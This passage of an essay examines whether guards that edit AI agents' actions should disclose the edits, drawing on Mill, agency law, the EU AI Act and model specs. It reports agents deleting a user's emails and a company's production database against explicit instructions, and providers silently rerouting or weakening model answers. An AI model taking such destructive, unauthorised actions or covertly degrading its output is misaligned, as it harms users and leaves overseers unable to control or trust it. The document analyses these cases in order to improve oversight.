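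The study received wide attention, but the errors continued. *Gene name errors*, a 2021 follow-up, found them in 30.9% of papers with gene lists. The follow-up used a broader set of journals and also counted names that had become five-digit numbers, the form in which Excel stores dates, so the increase doesn't show that the problem grew. Within the new sample, the rate stayed about the same from 2014 to 2020.

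Telling people that Excel converts data automatically therefore did little to help them catch particular conversions. Microsoft later added a setting that turns the conversion off, but it only helps users who already know that Excel is changing their data.

Some of the changes also can't be reversed from the spreadsheet alone. *Gene Updater* presents a tool that restores the original names. When its developers tried it on files published in June 2022, 28 of the 81 files with gene names contained date errors, and the tool could repair most of them. It failed where MARC1 and MARCH1 had turned into the same date and the file had no other description of the gene. A correction that keeps the original next to the new version avoids this loss, even if nobody notices the change for years.

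### AI services that switched models

Three AI services have answered some requests with a different model from the one the user chose, or with a deliberately weakened one. This differs from editing an agent's action, but both raise the question of who knew about the change. The companies' statements show that each change had some public notice, although users didn't always learn of a switch when it happened, and critics called several of the changes secret.

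On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Later that month, subscribers complained that their chosen model's answers had changed. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that ChatGPT switched models for individual messages and would name the active model "when asked".

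A user who read the announcement could know that switches might happen, but had to ask whether one had. This corresponds to level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Turley's post explained the system but didn't promise a notice with each switch. The Decoder notes that the post described a broader range of conversations than the announcement, including "sensitive or emotional topics" as well as acute distress. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users couldn't turn the switching off.

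In early 2026 OpenAI began rerouting some Codex requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2 when a classifier detected possible hacking. OpenAI had warned that its monitors might affect legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page named GPT-5.2 as the fallback, but at the time only the latest test version of the command-line program displayed a notice of the rerouting. OpenAI planned to add the notice to its other Codex programs within days.

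At least one user discovered the switch without a notice. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum post from February, a paying subscriber describes turning on detailed logs after Codex suddenly became slower and felt different, and finding the older model's name. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by April users could see a notice in the program or app. He also cites dozens of reports of false alarms, and notes that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests.

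Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with some safeguards that users would see and others that they would not. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the user saw a notice and a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. If a request related to building advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a technical document published with the model, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

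Anthropic disclosed the fallback to a weaker model from the start. The hidden reduction in quality was a silent correction, although Anthropic had described it in a public document, which is how it came to light. After a day of criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible too and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Willison reports that it also apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

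| Service | What the company announced | Notice when it happened | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive conversations | switching to a reasoning model | only if the user asked | an explanation from OpenAI |
| Codex, possible hacking | effects on security work, and rerouting to GPT-5.2 | at first only in a test version | notices in the program and app |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology | fallback to a weaker model | yes | narrower biology classifier |
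| Fable 5, building AI models | reduced effectiveness | none | visible fallback |

A visible switch to a weaker model also makes false alarms easier to work around. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology classifier because perfecting it first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. A biologist with a harmless question could see that a weaker model had answered, and could rephrase the question or look elsewhere. An AI researcher given a silently weakened answer might have concluded that the idea itself was bad.

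Anthropic was already showing notices for hacking and biological weapons, where evasion could do serious harm. That weakens one possible defense of silence, which is that a notice helps people evade a safeguard by telling them which requests the classifier flags. Anthropic's quick reversal also suggests that it didn't consider secrecy essential in this case.

### The corrections nobody reports

All these cases became known because something went wrong, someone investigated, or the company published what it was doing. If a silent correction gives the user what they wanted, nobody has a reason to look for it. MCAS may have worked correctly on other flights without the pilots noticing, and the crash reports can't show how often. The F-16's successes are easier to count because a pilot who survives a dive knows that something happened.

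We can't tell how often a service that silently edits requests gets them wrong from the number of complaints alone. Suppose 100 people complain, and one in ten users with a bad edit notices and complains. The service then made about 1,000 bad edits. That would be 10% of its edits if it made 10,000 in total, but only 0.1% if it made a million.

The gene-name studies come closest to solving this problem, because the researchers searched published files systematically instead of waiting for complaints. But they counted only the papers that contained an error, not how many of Excel's date conversions were wanted. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% is an estimate of how many requests the hidden safeguard would affect, but not of how many of those would be false alarms. A company could measure both wanted and unwanted changes by logging every edit and asking a random sample of users whether they would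 have accepted it.

### An inbox and an instruction to wait

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Only her instruction, "don't action until I tell you to", required the agent to wait. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

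Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for a model to process, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. The large inbox triggered compaction, which removed the instruction to wait. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger it, so the agent's weeks of good behavior there did not reveal the problem.

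An enforced pause would have held each deletion until Yue approved it, regardless of how much of her instruction remained. To avoid 200 separate requests, the system could have asked her to approve one list and let the agent delete only the emails on it.

Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the software could have blocked all deletions until she had seen them, and even a pause would have been unnecessary. The block wouldn't have inconvenienced her, because she didn't want any email deleted at that stage. This option is easy to overlook when an agent receives full access to an account at the start.

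### A database deleted in seconds

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a problem with login credentials while working in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

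*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted a company's database despite instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. The reports don't attribute this failure to compaction, so keeping an instruction in the prompt may not be enough to make an agent follow it. The agent's "confession" doesn't establish why it acted, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match the actual cause of its behavior.

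Crane put more blame on the systems around the agent. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Railway's interface let a single call delete the volume and its backups without confirmation, and the agent could use an access token with broad permissions. The deletion took nine seconds, leaving no realistic chance to interrupt it.

Either Cursor or Railway could have enforced a pause before the deletion. A pause in Cursor would have worked only if its guard recognized the call as a deletion, and filters of this kind had failed in many of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. A pause at Railway would have caught the deletion however the agent sent the call. In either case, the request for approval might have looked routine unless it showed that the volume held the live database and its backups.

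A narrower access token would have helped without requiring anyone's approval, since an agent that can reach only the test environment can't delete live data. A delay before deletion would also have helped by giving the user time to notice the missing data and restore it, even if the agent ignored its instructions and nobody read the approval request. Railway eventually recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

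## Arguments and rules about consent, authority and disclosure

A guard that silently replaced the deletions with something harmless would have saved Yue's emails and Crane's database, and both people would probably have been grateful. An objection to silent correction must therefore hold even when the outcome is good. The usual objection is about who gets to decide. Long before AI agents existed, philosophers asked when one person may override another for that person's own good, and lawyers worked out what someone acting on another person's behalf must tell that person.

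### The argument against silent correction

The argument has three premises:

1. The edit settles a question in which the user has a stake.
2. The user would want to know about the edit.
3. A user who doesn't know about it can't object, undo it or learn from it.

If all three are true, the guard has taken a decision that belonged to the user.

Suppose a user pastes an error log into a message to a supplier, and the log contains a password. The guard removes it. The first premise fails here, because the user never meant to send the password and so had nothing to decide. But the user would certainly want to know, since the password may be in other copies of the log and may need changing. If the guard doesn't tell the user, they can't decide whether to change it.

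Halving a purchase is a much clearer violation. For example, an employee asks an agent to order 40 chairs for $2,000, but the employer's limit is $1,000, so the guard changes the order to 20. The employer is entitled to set the limit, but it only rules out the $2,000 order. It doesn't settle whether to buy 20 of these chairs, buy 40 cheaper ones or ask for more money. The employee also may not find out that only 20 chairs were ordered until 40 guests arrive.

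The first premise is harder to judge when a guard changes an email's recipient. Suppose the agent addresses a contract to the wrong Dana, and the guard substitutes the Dana the user has been writing to all week. If the guard is right, the edit only carries out the user's earlier decision about who should get the contract. If it's wrong, the contract goes to the wrong person and nobody can recall it. The guard can't determine whether it is right without asking, so a defense of the edit has to rest on the information the guard had when it acted.

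A guard that narrows a deletion to local files without telling the user can still mislead them, although this change seems easier to defend because the user can delete the remaining copies later. Suppose a former customer asks for their files to be deleted, and the user gives the task to an agent. The guard deletes only the copies on the user's laptop, leaves those on the server, and doesn't tell the user. The user then writes back to the customer that everything is gone, which is false.

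A guard can be entitled to edit an action and still be wrong to hide the edit. These cases separate the two questions, which the argument conflates. The first premise is mostly about whether the guard may edit the action at all, while the other two are about whether the user should be told.

### Replies in defense of silence

Users can consent in advance. Someone who switches on "always remove passwords from outgoing messages" has agreed to each later edit that does so, much as with a spam filter, and can also choose not to be notified. For any edit the user could have foreseen, this consent fully answers the argument. It is a weak answer for a setting such as "make my purchases safer", because few people who agreed to that would expect 20 chairs. A provider also can't assume such consent from everyone, since Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their standing rules.

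A notice for every edit could also recreate alert fatigue. In the earlier branch example, the user lost 10 minutes to a wrong edit that was disclosed and 60 to a silent one, so a notice saves 50 minutes whenever the edit is wrong. If the notice takes five seconds to read, it saves time on average only when more than one edit in 600 is wrong. A guard that strips tracking codes from web links may well be wrong less often than that, in which case its notices would waste time and people would learn to ignore later ones. A guard that guesses recipients is almost certainly wrong more often, so its notices would save time. The reply therefore justifies silence about trivial, accurate edits, and users have a reason to want that silence because it makes them more likely to read the notices that matter.

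Disclosure can also help an attacker. Suppose a fraudster takes over an employee's account and asks the agent to send out customer records. If the guard substitutes dummy data and discloses the change, the fraudster will try something else. If it doesn't disclose the change, the fraudster wastes time while the security team watches. But if the guard mistakes an honest employee for a fraudster, that employee could unknowingly send dummy data to an auditor. A company that uses silent edits should at least make sure its security team sees each one immediately and can correct mistakes.

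Attacks on agents usually come from a third party who planted instructions in a web page or an email, so the guard can tell the user what it changed without telling the attacker. It can also disclose the edit but withhold the rule that triggered it.

Finally, a guard arguably needs no permission for an edit that only removes a harm to others, but it should still tell the user about the edit. Nobody has a right to send a colleague's medical file to a stranger, so removing the file takes nothing the user was entitled to. The edited email still goes out in the user's name, though, and may promise an attachment that isn't there. Blocking the email would have protected the colleague equally well, so the colleague's interests don't justify sending an altered version without telling the user.

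### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows is unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, Mill thinks the onlooker may seize the person and turn them back without violating their liberty, because the person "does not desire to fall into the river". If harm is possible but not certain, he thinks the onlooker should warn the person and then let them cross. Mill makes exceptions for children, delirious people, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

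Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986) under the name soft paternalism. When a choice endangers only the person making it, others may interfere if the choice isn't substantially voluntary, for instance because the person lacks an important fact. They may also interfere temporarily to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits overriding an informed, voluntary choice for the person's own good.

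A pause is close to what Mill and Feinberg allow, since it delays the action until the user has the facts. A block can do the same if the guard explains the danger and lets the action proceed when the user insists. If the guard still refuses, and the action would harm only the user, the block is hard paternalism.

Correction goes further than Mill's onlooker, who turns the walker back but doesn't force them to take another route to a different place. Mill also allows force without warning only when there is no time to give one, and an agent can nearly always wait. His exception for people too absorbed to reflect seems to fit a developer approving a fiftieth request. That supports a more forceful interruption, but only until the developer stops to read the request.

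The analogy understates the case for guards in one respect, because the walker chose to cross the bridge, whereas users often never chose what their agent is about to do. Blocking a deletion that the agent came up with doesn't override the user's will, so it needs much less justification than blocking one that the user typed out. Substituting a different action needs justification in both cases, because the user didn't choose that action either.

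### What a human agent would owe

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, sets out what an agent owes the principal, the person the agent acts for. Its commentary treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so it doesn't impose duties on software, but its account of what delegation normally involves is still useful here.

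Section 8.09 requires agents to stay within their actual authority and follow the principal's lawful instructions. Section 8.11 requires them to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's duties. A human assistant who was told to buy 40 chairs, bought 20 and kept quiet would probably breach both sections. An assistant who crossed out a stray password would probably be within their authority, because the principal would obviously agree, but would still have to mention it.

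The duty to inform has limits that resemble two of the replies. A principal can consent to silence by indicating that they don't want certain facts, and an agent needn't pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else. Similarly, anti-money-laundering laws in many countries forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicious payment. This can justify refusing a payment without explanation, but it wouldn't justify sending the customer's money somewhere else.

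Under the Restatement, keeping the result of an unauthorized act generally doesn't bind a person who didn't know the material facts. By the same reasoning, a provider can't treat a lack of complaints about silent edits as approval.

It is less clear whom the guard acts for. If an employer installed it, the employer is the principal, and a guard that enforces the employer's rules is working as intended. The employee then has a weaker right to decide, but still has to answer to clients for messages sent in the employee's name. The employee can't do that without knowing what the messages contained.

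### Between silence and a pause

Designers don't have to choose between hiding an edit and stopping the agent until someone approves it.

| Form | When the user can learn of the edit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log | whenever they open it | most people have no reason to look |
| End-of-task summary | when the run ends | may come too late for an email |
| Notice with a delay before the action | before it takes effect | no protection if the user is away |
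| Notice with a period for undoing | just after it takes effect | useless for actions nobody can undo |

A summary is better than a log, and after a two-minute task the user gets it almost as soon as the edit is made. After an overnight run, colleagues may have been acting on the altered email for hours before the user reads the summary. A summary can also prevent notice fatigue by grouping edits, with one line for the 18 links that lost their tracking codes and a separate line at the top for the changed recipient.

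A designer who offers a period for undoing has to decide what the user may undo. The user might want to cancel the 20 chairs or to place the original order for 40. The original order is the action that the guard classified as risky, so allowing it means letting the user override the guard. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Google Cloud has suggested bundling an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them as a unit. This would help most when several later steps depend on an edit that turns out to be wrong.

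### When a click counts as consent

An agent pauses to get the user's agreement, but a click is only evidence of agreement. A developer who has read ten requests to run a code formatter and approves the eleventh without reading it has still decided that this kind of action is fine. The click works like a standing rule that covers what the developer has come to expect, but not a command to delete the customer database that appears in the same window. On this view, the testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command were careless, but most of them never consented to it.

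Agency law supports this view. An agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. An assistant who knows that the boss signs everything without reading it could hardly treat a signature as approval for a bizarre payment. A company is in a similar position if it suspects that its users approve requests by reflex, as Anthropic does.

Even when users consider an approval request carefully, their approval may reflect the agent's choice more than their own. Mitchell and colleagues point to anchoring, the tendency to agree with an AI system's decision when people see it before forming their own. Approval requests create this condition because they always present the agent's decision first.

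Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). Each analyst used an AI coding agent to analyze data, made four analytical decisions, and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

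The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's randomly chosen preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Most analysts correctly remembered what they had decided, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

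The trial weakens the assumption that a correction becomes the user's own choice once the user has seen and accepted it. Many users would probably say yes whether the agent said "I've cut the order to 20 chairs, OK?" or "I've switched to 40 cheaper chairs, OK?" Showing both options without recommending either would leave the user more of the decision. The trial isn't evidence about silent correction, because the agent argued openly. Both options were defensible, so following the agent's advice wasn't a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

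### Who may refuse a clear wish

Sometimes a user has read the request, understands the risk and still wants the action, but a rule they set earlier may block it. For example, a person who set a spending limit in January may want to exceed it in June, and a guard should normally let them change it. If they set the limit to prevent impulsive purchases, the change could take effect a day later.

Employers have a strong claim over their own money, data and accounts, but a much weaker one over a private message an employee sends from a work laptop. Employers also come closest to having a right to edit. For example, many companies automatically add a legal disclaimer to outgoing email, which seems unobjectionable because staff know about it and the text is always the same.

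A provider may refuse to let its product harm other people, but it has little right to stop users from deleting their own photographs, beyond asking them to confirm. Claude Code's hard denies are easier to defend because a user can still run the command by hand. That defense would be weaker for users who rely on an agent because they can't use a keyboard or don't know how to write the command.

The law can forbid an action even if the user and the provider both want it. But a guard enforces a developer's interpretation of the law, and a cautious developer may block anything that might be illegal. Users are then prevented from taking some legal actions, which is a good reason to tell them who made the rule that stopped them.

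### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that tidies a personal inbox would normally fall outside it. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.

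The article ties the amount of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, and doesn't require anyone to approve each action. Its closest rule to a mandatory pause covers remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

Article 14 doesn't mention guards that edit actions. Silent correction fits badly with it, because people can't reverse an edit they don't know about. However, the article gives oversight powers to whoever is assigned oversight, who need not be the user. A company could argue that it complies if a supervisor sees every edit, even if the edits are hidden from the employee using the agent.

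These duties don't apply yet. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, so companies still have no official benchmark for effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for including little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision point.

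### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a non-binding document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents addresses the choice between responses to risky actions more directly than Article 14 does. The report acknowledges that people can't approve every step of a long task, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would also let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

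The companion report recommends that organisations running agents decide which consequential decisions to flag to users as they happen. It describes a Chinese industry alliance's commitment to actively flag critical operations, and concludes that a record available for later review isn't enough when users can't monitor every step. Recording a changed recipient only in a debug log would therefore not be enough. Stripping a tracking code presumably wouldn't need flagging, so the recommendation largely allows for the point about notice fatigue.

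### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the Spec's "chain of command", which determines whether OpenAI's, developers' or users' instructions prevail when they conflict. It says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer partial answer.

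OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026 based on five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that another of the five, honesty, covers being truthful about what the model does.

The revised Spec also comes close to the argument against silent correction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can raise the concern, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts. This resembles Mill's view that someone about to cross a bridge that might be unsafe should be warned, not forcibly stopped.

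The revision also allows users to override the principle that models should control and communicate side effects, which they couldn't do before. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports that a Claude model he consulted saw no practical difference. The change is consistent with advance consent as long as the user makes the choice. But developers rank above users in the chain of command, so a developer could presumably also switch off the reports without the user's consent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

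Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit about altered work. Claude may decline all or part of a task, or suggest a safer route, but it shouldn't do something other than what the user requested unless the user asks for that, which in effect rules out silent corrections. It should be open about declining, but needn't give its reasons. Under the constitution, it is a form of dishonesty to present a deliberately weakened result as a full effort. For agents, the constitution also says that stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

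Both documents govern the model, and a guard is separate software. Even an honest model can't report an edit that the guard hides from it. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5 exposed a similar gap, because the company planned to weaken the model's answers in a way that the constitution forbids Claude from choosing itself. A disclosure rule would have to cover the whole product to close this gap. The simplest version would have the guard list its edits in the summary the user reads, whether or not the agent knows about them.
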